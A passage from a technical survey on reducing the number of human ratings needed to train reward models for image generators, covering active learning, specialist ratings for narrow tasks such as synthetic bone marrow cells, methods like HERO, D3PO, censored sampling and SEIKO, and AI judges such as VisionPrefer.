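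This differs from the first rule, which gives a 50% pair the highest possible value, because $p(1-p)$ measures only how strongly a label depends on the score gap, not how uncertain that gap is. If the ensemble's estimates of the gap have a small variance $v$, the expected information is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)v$ (in natural units instead of bits). When the models agree on the gap, $v$ is zero, so the label provides no expected information, whatever $p$ is.

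Choosing image pairs by ensemble disagreement misses errors that all the models share. All five reward models that Mannering and colleagues tested favoured attractive faces. An ensemble of those five would probably agree on a pair with one attractive face and one plain one, so the pair would rank near the bottom of the list for rating, even though a label from someone who judged only the image quality might provide the information the models lack.

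### Keeping a batch varied

Annotators usually label pairs in batches, and the pairs that score highest one at a time may be near copies of one another. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they selected pairs by ensemble disagreement alone. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety:

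$$\text{value} = U + \beta\left[\log D - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi(n+1)\right]$$

Here $D$ is twice the distance from a prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole collection, measured in a $d$-dimensional space where similar prompts lie close together. $n$ is the number of prompts no farther away than that neighbour that are already labelled or in the batch. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. An isolated prompt therefore gets a bonus, and each selected prompt lowers the value of its neighbours.

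The method can select prompts that are odd rather than useful. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts may also lie far from everything else, in which case the bonus would favour them. Prompts typed by real users would need cleaning first.

### When the hard pairs are matters of taste

The pairs of generated images that are hardest for a reward model are often the ones annotators disagree about. For example, annotators mostly agreed when they compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with images from the much weaker GLIDE, and HPSv2 was nearly always right. They agreed less often when the comparison was with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and HPSv2 made more mistakes. A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% would choose many more of these close comparisons, where each label is less reliable.

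Active learning ought to find the pairs that the reward model gets wrong even though annotators mostly agree, and some such pairs do exist. HPSv2, for instance, made many mistakes when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN+CLIP, although annotators mostly agreed on which were better. Labels for these pairs correct a fault in the model rather than record differences in taste. But selecting pairs by predictive uncertainty will miss those that the model is confidently wrong about.

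Near-ties also take many votes to resolve. If two images' scores differ by 0.4, about 60% of people prefer the better one, and it takes about 95 votes before the usual 95% margin of error excludes an even split. If the scores differ by 0.1, it takes about 1,500 votes. A rule that keeps returning to the most uncertain pairs could use most of a budget on a few questions of taste, even though the answers would make little difference to a generator.

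Combining such a rule with an agreement filter like HPSv3's would be particularly wasteful, because the filter would discard most of the pairs the rule selected. If at least eight of nine voters must agree, a pair on which opinion is evenly split passes the filter about 4% of the time, so each pair kept would require about 230 votes.

An ensemble partly solves this problem because its members should all predict close to 50% once they have been trained on enough split votes. This may take many labels, and it works only if the features capture what people are divided about. Otherwise, the members' predictions may keep differing because each has fitted different noise.

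### Tests on language models

The main tests of these rules used text, and in several the labels did not come from people. Melo and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to image ratings because it used real human choices. It started from a pool of 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with each label hidden until the method selected that comparison. The ensemble consisted of small trainable networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. With BAL-PM, it needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict people's choices equally well on a separate test set. Selecting by ensemble disagreement alone was no better than random. BAL-PM's reduction in labels was similar (31% to 33%) with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

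On summaries of news articles, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels. Those labels still came from the Reddit pool, and a small set of 2,284 news comparisons was used only to test how well the model handled unfamiliar material. Selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement alone also helped on this test, so active learning may help more when the reward model judges material unlike its training data, as it does when a generator changes during fine-tuning.

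Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% for this kind of text data, similar to the 65.3% among ImageReward's annotators. So disagreement at that level doesn't rule out a saving.

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods for choosing which pairs of answers to have rated. They used one set of prompts about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, with answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which also uses information from earlier rounds, performed best and were the most stable. The other methods included choosing pairs by predictive uncertainty, by ensemble-style disagreement and by the largest predicted gap between the two answers.

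However, existing reward models supplied the labels in this comparison. Favouring near-ties is less risky when the labels come from a network that applies one consistent standard than when they come from hundreds of people with different tastes. Reward models also supplied the correct answers for the test, so the results don't show how well a model trained on the selected data would predict human choices.

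In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with direct preference optimization, the method that Diffusion-DPO adapts to images. They selected the pairs where the model predicted the largest gap between the two responses, the opposite of selecting by predictive uncertainty. Most of those predictions are right, so the labels change the model little, but when one is wrong, the training loss produces a large correction. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's film reviews to the original model's, averaged over nine runs.

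| Labels | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% |

The advantage is largest at 256 labels and shrinks after that. On summaries of Reddit posts, the same rule reached 60% with 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection.

These gains largely disappeared with newer models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected the prompts on which the language model's output was most unpredictable, then took the pairs with the largest predicted gap. They tested this method on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. The method did not consistently beat random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suspect that a model with extensive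 pretraining needs so little correction that almost any varied set of pairs will do.

Their selection rule did have one benefit, in that it seemed to prevent Gemma-2B's general ability from collapsing. Some trained models suffered such a collapse even though they won more than 70% of comparisons with their original versions. With one judge, Gemma-2B's average score on standard benchmarks fell 9.6 points after training on random pairs and rose 0.1 after training on selected ones. The drop varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 15.9 points) that a few failed runs probably account for most of it.

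Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result doesn't contradict BAL-PM's. The two studies also measure different things. A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better generator, and the saving in labels for one may not carry over to the other. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), also about language models, reports a more favourable result, matching or beating earlier methods with one-sixth of the data.

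### Guarantees on the number of labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many labels a method needs to predict the more popular output correctly for every pair. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, whereas theirs depends on how difficult the particular pairs are. They describe it as the first guarantee of its kind for this problem.

The idea is to stop asking about a pair once its winner is clear. Suppose the model estimates a score gap of 2.0 for one pair, with a margin of ±1.5, and a gap of 0.1 for another, with a margin of ±0.4. A rule that looks for the widest margin would select the first pair. But its whole range, from 0.5 to 3.5, lies above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so the winner could be either image. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm selects the pair with the largest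 value of

$$\text{margin} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They work out the saving for an artificial case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small score gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Reducing the widest margin each time takes a number of labels proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, because the method keeps returning to pairs it has already resolved. The new rule takes a number proportional to $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

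Both guarantees assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that no pair is an exact tie. The last assumption is awkward for images, because the required number of labels grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and there is no winner if people are evenly split. A practical system would have to stop collecting labels for a pair once its gap was clearly small, and treat it as a tie.

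In tests on human preferences between chatbot answers, models trained on pairs selected by the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than models trained on pairs selected by five alternatives, including random selection and D-optimal design. Zhao and Jun selected pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. They also used the trained models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models gave higher average scores to the answers picked using the rule than to those picked using the alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

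An experiment on artificial data shows how selecting pairs by predictive uncertainty can fail. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps, and nearly all of those 40 differed along the same direction in feature space. Predictive uncertainty mostly selected those 40, so the model learned little about other directions and did far worse than with any other selection method, including random selection. A reward model for images could fail in the same way if, for example, the annotation budget went to pairs comparing flat light with evening light and the model never learned about hands.

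### What has been tried with images

No one appears to have published a test of active learning for a reward model of generated images. This is surprising, because such a test would not need new annotators. Researchers could hide the labels in Pick-a-Pic or ImageReward's dataset and reveal each one only when a rule selected it, as Melo and colleagues did with text. HPDv3 would be less suitable because its filter has already removed many of the pairs on which people disagreed.

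Detecting a 33% saving in labels would require a large test set. Such a saving is equivalent to having 1.5 times as many labels. ImageReward gained roughly 0.7 points of accuracy from each doubling of its data, so 1.5 times as many labels would add about 0.4 points. The margin of error on ImageReward's own test set is at least ±1.2 points, too wide to detect that gain reliably.

The closest experiment on images is in Wang and Ma (2020), *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, which aimed to improve a network that scores photographs for faults such as blur and compression. Wang and Ma took 100,000 distorted photographs and compared the network's scores with those of nine methods that also use the undistorted original. They selected pairs that the network scored equally but another method scored very differently, and vice versa. Fifteen people with general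 knowledge of image processing rated the selected images in a laboratory. After each round, Wang and Ma trained the network on the old and new ratings, then used the updated network to select the next set.

On the first selected set, the rank correlation between the network's scores and people's ratings was 0.63. After one round of training, it was 0.82 on the second set, where the best of the nine other methods reached 0.73. After two rounds, it was 0.81 on the third set. The benefit was much smaller on four ordinary test collections. Compared with further training on the old ratings alone, the correlation after two rounds was 0.02 higher on one collection and within 0.01 on the other three. Active learning corrected specific weaknesses that have little effect on results in the usual tests. These comparisons don't separate the effect of choosing the pairs well from that of simply having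 new ratings.

Wang and Ma also point out that people can rate a selected pair as a tie. If the network had already given both photographs the same score, the label matches the network's prediction and may do little to improve it.

Ordinary datasets can also waste ratings on images that a model already scores accurately. Cao, Li and Ma (2022), in *Image Quality Assessment*, trained a quality model on an increasing number of older collections of rated photographs and tested it on the newest collection, SPAQ. The model's rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.72 with one older collection to 0.81 with three. By then many of SPAQ's photographs were easy for the model, so their ratings exposed few errors. Choosing only the hardest photographs would not have helped much, because those with the largest errors often looked alike. Cao and colleagues propose choosing photographs by combining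 a network that predicts the model's errors with a measure of variety.

Image researchers also use active selection to rank a fixed set of pictures with fewer comparisons. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) introduced one such method, ASAP. According to *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023), ASAP concentrates on pairs of similar quality because comparing a very good picture with a very bad one adds little information. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) describes another method, which estimates each annotator's reliability at the same time. These methods could make a well-measured test set cheaper to build, but they don't train a network to score new images.

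### The cost of images that nobody rates

Generating a pool of images to choose from may cost more than the ratings it saves, although candidate answers are often cheap for a company training a language model. Shen and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 500 prompts in every round. Generating 5,000 images instead would cost $150 per round at the 3 cents per image assumed earlier, while 500 labels would cost about $21 at 10 seconds each and $15 an hour.

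For the same $171, the team could buy about 1,700 random pairs, including their images. That is more than three times as many pairs, so active learning would have to reduce the number of labels needed by more than two thirds to break even. With a pathologist at an assumed $150 an hour, the labels would cost $208, and the total of $358 would buy about 750 random pairs, so a 33% saving in labels would roughly break even. Active learning compares better if the team can reuse the pool in later rounds or draw on existing images, such as the 14 million in DiffusionDB.

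Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, select prompts before generating any images from them, though they do this to train a generator rather than to reduce the number of human ratings needed. After each training step, they record how strongly the images from each prompt changed the generator. A small model learns to predict this from the prompt text alone, and prompts with higher predictions are more likely to be selected for the next step. With this method, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 44% as many steps to reach the final score achieved with random selection. The advantage also held on four reward models not used in training.

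An automatic check supplied the rewards, so the experiment involved no disagreement between people. But a similar model could predict which prompts are likely to give annotators informative pairs, which could save some of the $150.

### Near-duplicates, waiting and reuse

Generated images include many near-duplicates, and pairs from the same prompt often require the same judgment from the rater. BAL-PM's variety term would help spread the labels over different prompts, but it doesn't take the outputs into account. Two unrelated prompts can both produce a hand with six fingers, so a version for images would also need to measure variety in the pictures. Wang and Ma found that when their network had a weakness, other methods kept finding more examples of it. They therefore limited each type of distortion to three appearances per comparison and each photograph's content to two.

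Selecting individual pairs is also poorly suited to rankings. ImageReward's annotators ranked all the images for a prompt together, so a selection rule could choose the prompt and the images, but not a single pair.

Retraining takes little compute in the text experiments because most of the network stays frozen. Shen and colleagues compute the features once, and training a small network on 10,000 labels then takes a few minutes. Training ImageReward or HPSv3 also changed weights in the backbone, so repeating either procedure after every few hundred labels would take far more compute. Freezing the whole backbone would avoid this, but if the frozen features don't encode the difference between a malformed hand and a normal one, the model can't learn to detect the flaw, whichever images are rated.

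Large annotation teams would spend much of their time waiting for the model to retrain. Fifty annotators, the number HPSv2 had, would label 500 pairs in 100 seconds at 10 seconds per pair. If retraining takes an hour, they would be idle 97% of the time. A batch of 50,000 pairs would keep them busy for almost three hours, but the project would then have very few rounds of selection. In Shen and colleagues' tests, D-optimal design worked better with smaller batches. Annotators could label one batch while the model trains on the previous one, but each batch would then be chosen with a slightly outdated model. A single pathologist would spend a smaller share of the time waiting, since 500 labels at the same speed take 83 minutes. That makes active learning easier to justify for a scarce specialist than for a large team of contract workers.

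A team could save time by selecting pairs with a small, quickly trained model and using the labels to train a large one at the end, but the selected pairs may suit only the model used to select them. Selection with a CLIP-based model might produce many pairs that expose CLIP's trouble with word order, while a vision-language model might already handle those and need labels on lighting or anatomy. In the text experiments above, the same network was used to select the data and then trained on the labels, so the results don't show how much of the saving would remain with a different backbone. That gap matters because ratings usually stay in use longer than the model they were collected for. Pick-a-Pic's choices, for example, went into the training data of HPSv3, which has a different backbone from PickScore.

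Mixing in some random pairs would make a selected dataset safer to reuse. The test set should be entirely random in any case. If a rule also selects the test pairs, preference accuracy will reflect how hard those pairs were for one model, so it won't be a fair way to compare two models.

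## Training for one task with a few hundred or thousand ratings

Another way to save ratings is to train the reward model for one narrow task. A general model has to judge images of any subject according to many people's preferences, and ImageReward reached only 65% accuracy with rankings for 8,000 prompts. Many users want something much narrower, such as a hand with five fingers or a believable picture of one type of cell, and a few hundred or a few thousand ratings can be enough for that.

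A narrow goal is easier to learn because the rater answers the same question every time, about images that all show roughly the same thing. The rated images also come from the generator that engineers are about to tune, so the reward model doesn't have to generalize from images made by older generators. The generator can usually produce good images already, so tuning only has to make it do so more often.

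The reward model doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose that 21% of a generator's images are acceptable, and filtering with the reward model keeps 90% of the acceptable images and 8% of the others. Then 75% of the images that pass are acceptable. Sun and colleagues achieved an improvement of that size in their study of bone marrow cells, though by fine-tuning the generator instead of filtering.

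### One pathologist and 3,936 cells

Sun and colleagues first trained a small diffusion model on 128 real images of each of 16 cell types, at 64 by 64 pixels. The model took a cell type as its input instead of a written prompt, because existing image-and-text networks handled the scientific names poorly. The team had also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, but the cells it generated had an artistic style and did not look like real slides.

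The expert in this study was a pathologist, who inspected 3,936 synthetic images against seven criteria:

- the size of the cell
- the shape and size of its nucleus
- how much of the cell the nucleus fills
- the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm around the nucleus
- the pattern of the chromatin (DNA and proteins) inside the nucleus
- inclusions
- granules

One violation was enough to make an image "implausible". To save time, the pathologist recorded only the verdict, not the reason. At an assumed 20 seconds per image and $150 an hour, rating the whole set would take 22 hours and cost about $3,300.

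In the reward model, a network that can already recognize cell types turns each image into a list of features. A second, smaller network combines these features with the requested cell type and predicts the pathologist's verdict.

Sun and colleagues enlarged the training set without more work from the pathologist. They assigned each real image a random cell type and labelled the pair implausible if the type was wrong. With 16 types, about 15 in 16 of the assigned types are wrong. These examples teach the reward model to reject even a realistic image of a monocyte when the prompt asked for a basophil.

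For fine-tuning, the team minimized a loss with two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[r(x,c)\log p(x \mid c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p(x \mid c)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the predicted plausibility of image $x$ for cell type $c$, and $p$ is the probability that the generator produces that image. A synthetic image with a plausibility of 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second part keeps the generator learning from real cells, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

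A pathologist then judged 400 images from the generator before fine-tuning and 400 from the generator after it. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%. Basophils improved from 16% to 100%, but monocytes only from 12% to 40%. (With 25 images per cell type, these two comparisons are rough.)

The generator's images also became more useful for training other networks. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the 16 cell types and tested them on real images. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

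| Images used to train the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's ratings | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's ratings and mislabelled real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The pathologist's ratings and the mislabelled real images together closed more than four fifths of the gap between untuned synthetic images and real ones, with most of that gain coming from the ratings. When the team repeated the experiment with a tenth of the ratings (about 394 images), the classifiers still improved markedly. At the assumed speed and pay, rating that many images would cost about $330.

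The automatic feedback came from a classifier that checked whether each image matched its cell type. Sun and colleagues used a different method to incorporate this feedback into training than they used for the pathologist's, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the value of a specialist than the table suggests. The automatic feedback also narrowed the range of images. It reduced the share of real cells with a close synthetic counterpart from 52% to 44%, but the pathologist's feedback raised it to 57%.

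A specialist can also teach a generator distinctions that its training data lacked. The original labels grouped band neutrophils with segmented neutrophils, whose nuclei have several lobes. The pathologist labelled examples of each, and the generator learned to produce them separately. The published accuracy for telling the two forms apart is 71.88%, which matches 23 out of 32, so the test may have used only 32 images.

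The main weakness is the reliance on one person's standard. In the first round of ratings, 38% of the untuned generator's images were rated plausible, compared with 21% in the final evaluation, a difference far too large to be chance. Either the pathologist had become stricter or a second pathologist did the evaluation, and Sun and colleagues do not say which. The rise to 75% is large by either baseline, but if the same person did the first ratings and the final evaluation, it mainly shows that the generator learned to satisfy that person. The classifier results are better evidence because they rest on real images whose labels several specialists had agreed on.

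### Later studies with medical specialists

Recent medical studies tend to give specialists jobs other than rating thousands of images. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a dermatologist write a checklist for each of 20 skin conditions, covering the lesion's location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, then applied the checklists to pairs of synthetic images, and the image that met more criteria won.

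Adding synthetic images to the training data of a skin disease classifier raised its accuracy by 9.0 points when the checklists had five parts, but by only 3.5 points when they were a single sentence. More feedback stopped helping after about 512 pairs, but that number is uncertain because Wang and colleagues measured it on successive versions of the generator from a single training run. The improvement may have stopped because further training no longer helped, regardless of the number of pairs.

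The study also compared two uses of the same feedback. Direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, raised the classifier's accuracy from 29.3% to 38.3%, while training through a reward model raised it to 33.5%. Medical experts also checked 200 images from each method. Of the images from direct optimization, 55.5% met at least three of the five criteria, compared with 38.9% of those from reward-model training and 18.5% of those from the generator before either kind of training.

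*CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) took its reward from a medical image-and-text network and used no human ratings in training. *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes scores from vision-language models or specialized evaluators as common in the field. Two physicians ranked synthetic chest X-rays for 100 cases without knowing which method had produced each image, and *CRAFT*'s images came first in 67%. But when the team added those X-rays to a classifier's training data, the classifier's accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 56.6% for the best alternative, a difference of two images in a test set of 495. Physicians can evidently prefer an image that is hardly any more useful for training.

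*PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2025) paints synthetic polyps into medical images, and medical experts still rate each result themselves, marking it "like" or "dislike". The system runs on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, and a round of fine-tuning takes up to 20 minutes. The interface shows every version of the generator as a branch of a tree, so a clinician can go back to an earlier one if a round of ratings makes the polyps worse.

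Having several pathologists independently rate the same synthetic cells would separate medical knowledge from one specialist's habits better than any of these designs does. Their disagreements would show how much the reward depends on the individual rater.

### D3PO and HERO: rating images during training

PrefPaint uses a method called D3PO, in which people rate new images while the generator trains. The generator makes two images from the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. For each denoising step $t$, the loss is

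$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(x^{+}_{t-1} \mid x^{+}_{t}, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{+}_{t-1} \mid x^{+}_{t}, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p(x^{-}_{t-1} \mid x^{-}_{t}, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{-}_{t-1} \mid x^{-}_{t}, c)}\right)$$

where $x^{+}$ is the preferred image, $x^{-}$ is the rejected one and $p_{\text{ref}}$ belongs to a frozen copy of the generator. This is direct preference optimization applied to each denoising step, so one choice provides a signal at every step. The signal is crude, because it treats every step towards the preferred image as better than the matching step towards the other, even if the two images differ only in a thumb.

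D3PO needs about 5,000 ratings for a task such as correcting malformed hands. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, set out to reduce that number. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. The generator makes 64 or 128 images from one prompt.
2. A person marks each image "good" or "bad" and picks the best of the good ones.
3. A small network learns to turn each image into a vector, so that good images lie close to the best one and bad images lie further away.
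4. Each image's reward is the cosine similarity between its vector and the best image's.
5. DDPO, which needs only a score for each image, fine-tunes the generator on these rewards.
6. The next images start from slightly altered copies of the noise that produced the good ones. Half of them start from the noise behind the best image.

The network in step 3 learns by contrast. If $S$ is the similarity between two vectors, the loss for one good and one bad image is

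$$\max\{\,S(\text{best}, \text{bad}) - S(\text{best}, \text{good}) + 0.5,\; 0\,\}$$

If the good image has a similarity of 0.9 and the bad one 0.2, the loss is zero. If they have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.3, so training moves the two similarities further apart. The published formula swaps the two similarities, which would push the good images away.

The vectors turn a yes-or-no mark into a graded reward. A good image that closely resembles the best one gets a higher reward than one that barely passed. On one task, this version succeeded on 91% of 200 images, compared with 78% when every good image received a reward of 1 and every bad image 0.

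For the prompt "1 hand", a success is a hand with exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. Stable Diffusion 1.5 managed this 11.9% of the time. HERO reached 34.2% with 1,152 ratings, and D3PO had reached 33.3% with about 5,000, so about two thirds of the hands were still wrong with either method. The D3PO figure comes from its own paper, where different people judged which hands looked normal, so the real gap between the two methods may be somewhat larger.

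People took about half a second to mark an image and up to ten seconds to pick the best one, so 1,152 ratings took about 11 minutes. Each round of fine-tuning then took two and a half minutes, so the person spent more time waiting than rating.

Hiranaka and colleagues also tested four other prompts, with 512 ratings each. The table shows the share of successful images. "Rewritten prompt" means that GPT-4 added detail. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a few example images, here the four that the rater liked best. The PickScore column shows results from fine-tuning with that general reward model.

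| Task | Original generator | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 71% | 81% |
| A black cat sitting in a box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 75% |
| A narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 91% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 38% | 99.5% |

PickScore learned from hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, but HERO did better on all four tasks with 512 ratings. A general model of taste can fail on a specific request, such as the train window. Hiranaka and colleagues suspect that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way, so PickScore gives the generator little reward for drawing one. Still, PickScore doubled the success rate for the blue rose without any new ratings, and a rewritten prompt alone nearly solved the train window task, so it makes sense to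 try both before asking anyone to rate images.

Three people took part in the four tasks, and each judged the results of the training they had guided. That is reasonable if the goal is to satisfy one user. It is weaker evidence that other people would see the same improvement, although the written conditions for success were fairly strict.

HERO's success rates also depend on the saved noise, because the evaluated images started from it. Engineers who want the same results have to keep that noise along with the new generator. The resulting images are somewhat less varied than the original generator's.

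Some of what the generator learned carried over to other prompts. One rater had favoured green mountains and another snowy ones, and each preference also showed up in pictures of a hiker on a hill. In another test, a person rated images only for the prompt "sexy" and gave nudity low ratings. The share of safe images for 14 other risky prompts then rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

### Censored sampling: a few minutes of feedback

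If a generator mostly works but has one recurring fault, engineers can leave its weights alone. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, train a small reward model to recognize the fault and use it to steer each denoising step. At step $t$, they change the generator's noise estimate $\epsilon$ to

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon - \omega\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla \log r(\hat{x}_0)$$

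Here $\hat{x}_0$ is a prediction of the finished image, $r$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that this image is free of the fault, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the steering. The factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ is larger when the image is noisier. Each step moves the image a little in the direction that raises $r$.

| Fault | Rating time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke through a handwritten 7 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.4% |
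| Watermarks on pictures of churches | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Unwanted text in "A photo of a human" | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.2% |
| Visibly broken bedrooms | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.4% |

Such small datasets need careful handling. When faults are rare, Yoon and colleagues train five reward models, each on all the faulty images and a different random sample of the good ones. They multiply the five outputs, so an image gets a high reward only if all five models approve it. For the watermarks, this left 1.4% of images faulty, compared with 3.0% for a single model. (A further refinement of the steering brought the figure down to 0.8%.)

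When faults are common, the researchers collect ratings in rounds. After a first round on the tench pictures, they used the resulting reward model to steer the generator and rated the new images, so the new labels covered the faces that the model had missed. After three rounds, with ten faulty and ten good images per round, 2.2% of generated images had faces, compared with 6.8% when the same number of labels was collected all at once.

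Steering also did better than discarding bad images afterwards. With the reward model from the first round, steering left faces in 17.8% of the tench pictures. Filtering with the same model left faces in 32.0% of the pictures that passed, and only 28% passed. But steering requires extra computation for every image generated.

The few minutes of rating do not include checking that the method worked, which took Yoon and colleagues thousands of labels. They supplied all the ratings themselves, which matters little for watermarks but more for "broken" bedrooms. They judged variety only by eye, so a steered generator that avoided faults by drawing much the same bedroom every time would still score well in the table.

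### SEIKO: looking for images that the generator rarely makes

Censoring removes faults, but it can't take a generator much beyond what it already does. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, address goals for which the best images are rare at first. Their method, SEIKO, alternates between collecting scores for new images and fine-tuning the generator on a reward model trained on all the scores so far. In each round, it looks for the distribution of images $p$ that maximizes

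$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\hat{r}(x) + \hat{g}(x)\big] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{previous}})$$

$\hat{r}$ is the reward model's predicted score, and $\hat{g}$ is a bonus that grows with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a score of 6 for one kind of image, give or take 2, and 7 for another, give or take 0.5. With the bonus, they count as 8 and 7.5, so the generator makes more images of the first kind and experts rate more of them next. If their true score is 8, the generator has found a better kind of image, but if it is 6, the bonus shrinks along with the uncertainty and the generator turns to other images.

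A reward model is also uncertain about meaningless images, so the bonus alone could lead the generator to produce them. The two KL terms prevent this by penalizing images that differ too much from those of the original generator or the previous round. SEIKO trains the generator to produce images worth rating, whereas active learning usually chooses them from an existing pool.

In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the better of SEIKO's two versions reached an average aesthetic score of 8.17 out of 10. Collecting the same number of scores in advance, all on images from the original generator, gave 7.22. Collecting them in rounds without the uncertainty bonus and the drift penalty gave 6.24, so rating new images during training did not help by itself.

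The 15,360 scores used in this test came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which applies one fixed standard, rather than from people. A person taking 10 seconds per image would need about 43 hours to supply that many. Uehara and colleagues also evaluated the results with the same predictor, so the higher score may partly reflect reward hacking. It is still unknown whether SEIKO would reduce the number of ratings needed from a pathologist.

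### When a narrow goal stops being cheap

The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how often the generator already succeeds. HERO needs at least a few good images in the first round. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws about 15 normal hands in 128 attempts, which is more than enough. If it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the person rating a batch of 128 would have no good image to choose 88% of the time.

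Censoring has the opposite difficulty. Finding ten examples of a fault takes fewer than 100 ratings if the fault affects 12% of images, but about 1,000 if it affects 1%. All the text-to-image experiments above used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which fail often enough that raters find plenty of faults in a short session. Newer, better generators make fewer mistakes, so finding each one takes more ratings.

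Every new task also needs its own ratings. HERO's reward only measures similarity to the best image in the latest batch, so it can't score a different subject. At 512 ratings per task, about 1,100 tasks would need as many ratings as there were preference pairs used to train PickScore. Collecting separate ratings for each task isn't a problem for a laboratory that wants 16 types of cell, but a company whose users type millions of different prompts can't hold a rating session for each one. It can still use a small set of ratings to correct a fault that appears across many prompts, as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward.

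## Replacing human raters with AI judges and automatic checks

A company that can't hold a rating session for every kind of prompt can get labels in other ways. An AI judge can score or compare images instead of a person. Developers can also create pairs of images in which they already know which one is better. For some requests, such as "three red circles", an ordinary program can check the image.

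### VisionPrefer

In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision for all the annotation in their VisionPrefer dataset. They generated four images for each of about 179,000 prompts. GPT-4 Vision scored every image from 1 to 5 on prompt following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, with a short reason for each score. The fidelity instructions reuse examples from ImageReward's manual for human annotators. Ranking each prompt's images by their average score gave 1.2 million preference pairs.

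The researchers trained a reward model, VP-Score, on these labels and measured its preference accuracy on three human test sets. The averages in the table are harmonic means, which give more weight to low values.

| Reward model | Source of labels | ImageReward | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Contract workers | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| VP-Score | GPT-4 Vision | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
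| PickScore | Users | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| ImageReward | Contract workers | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 66.3% |

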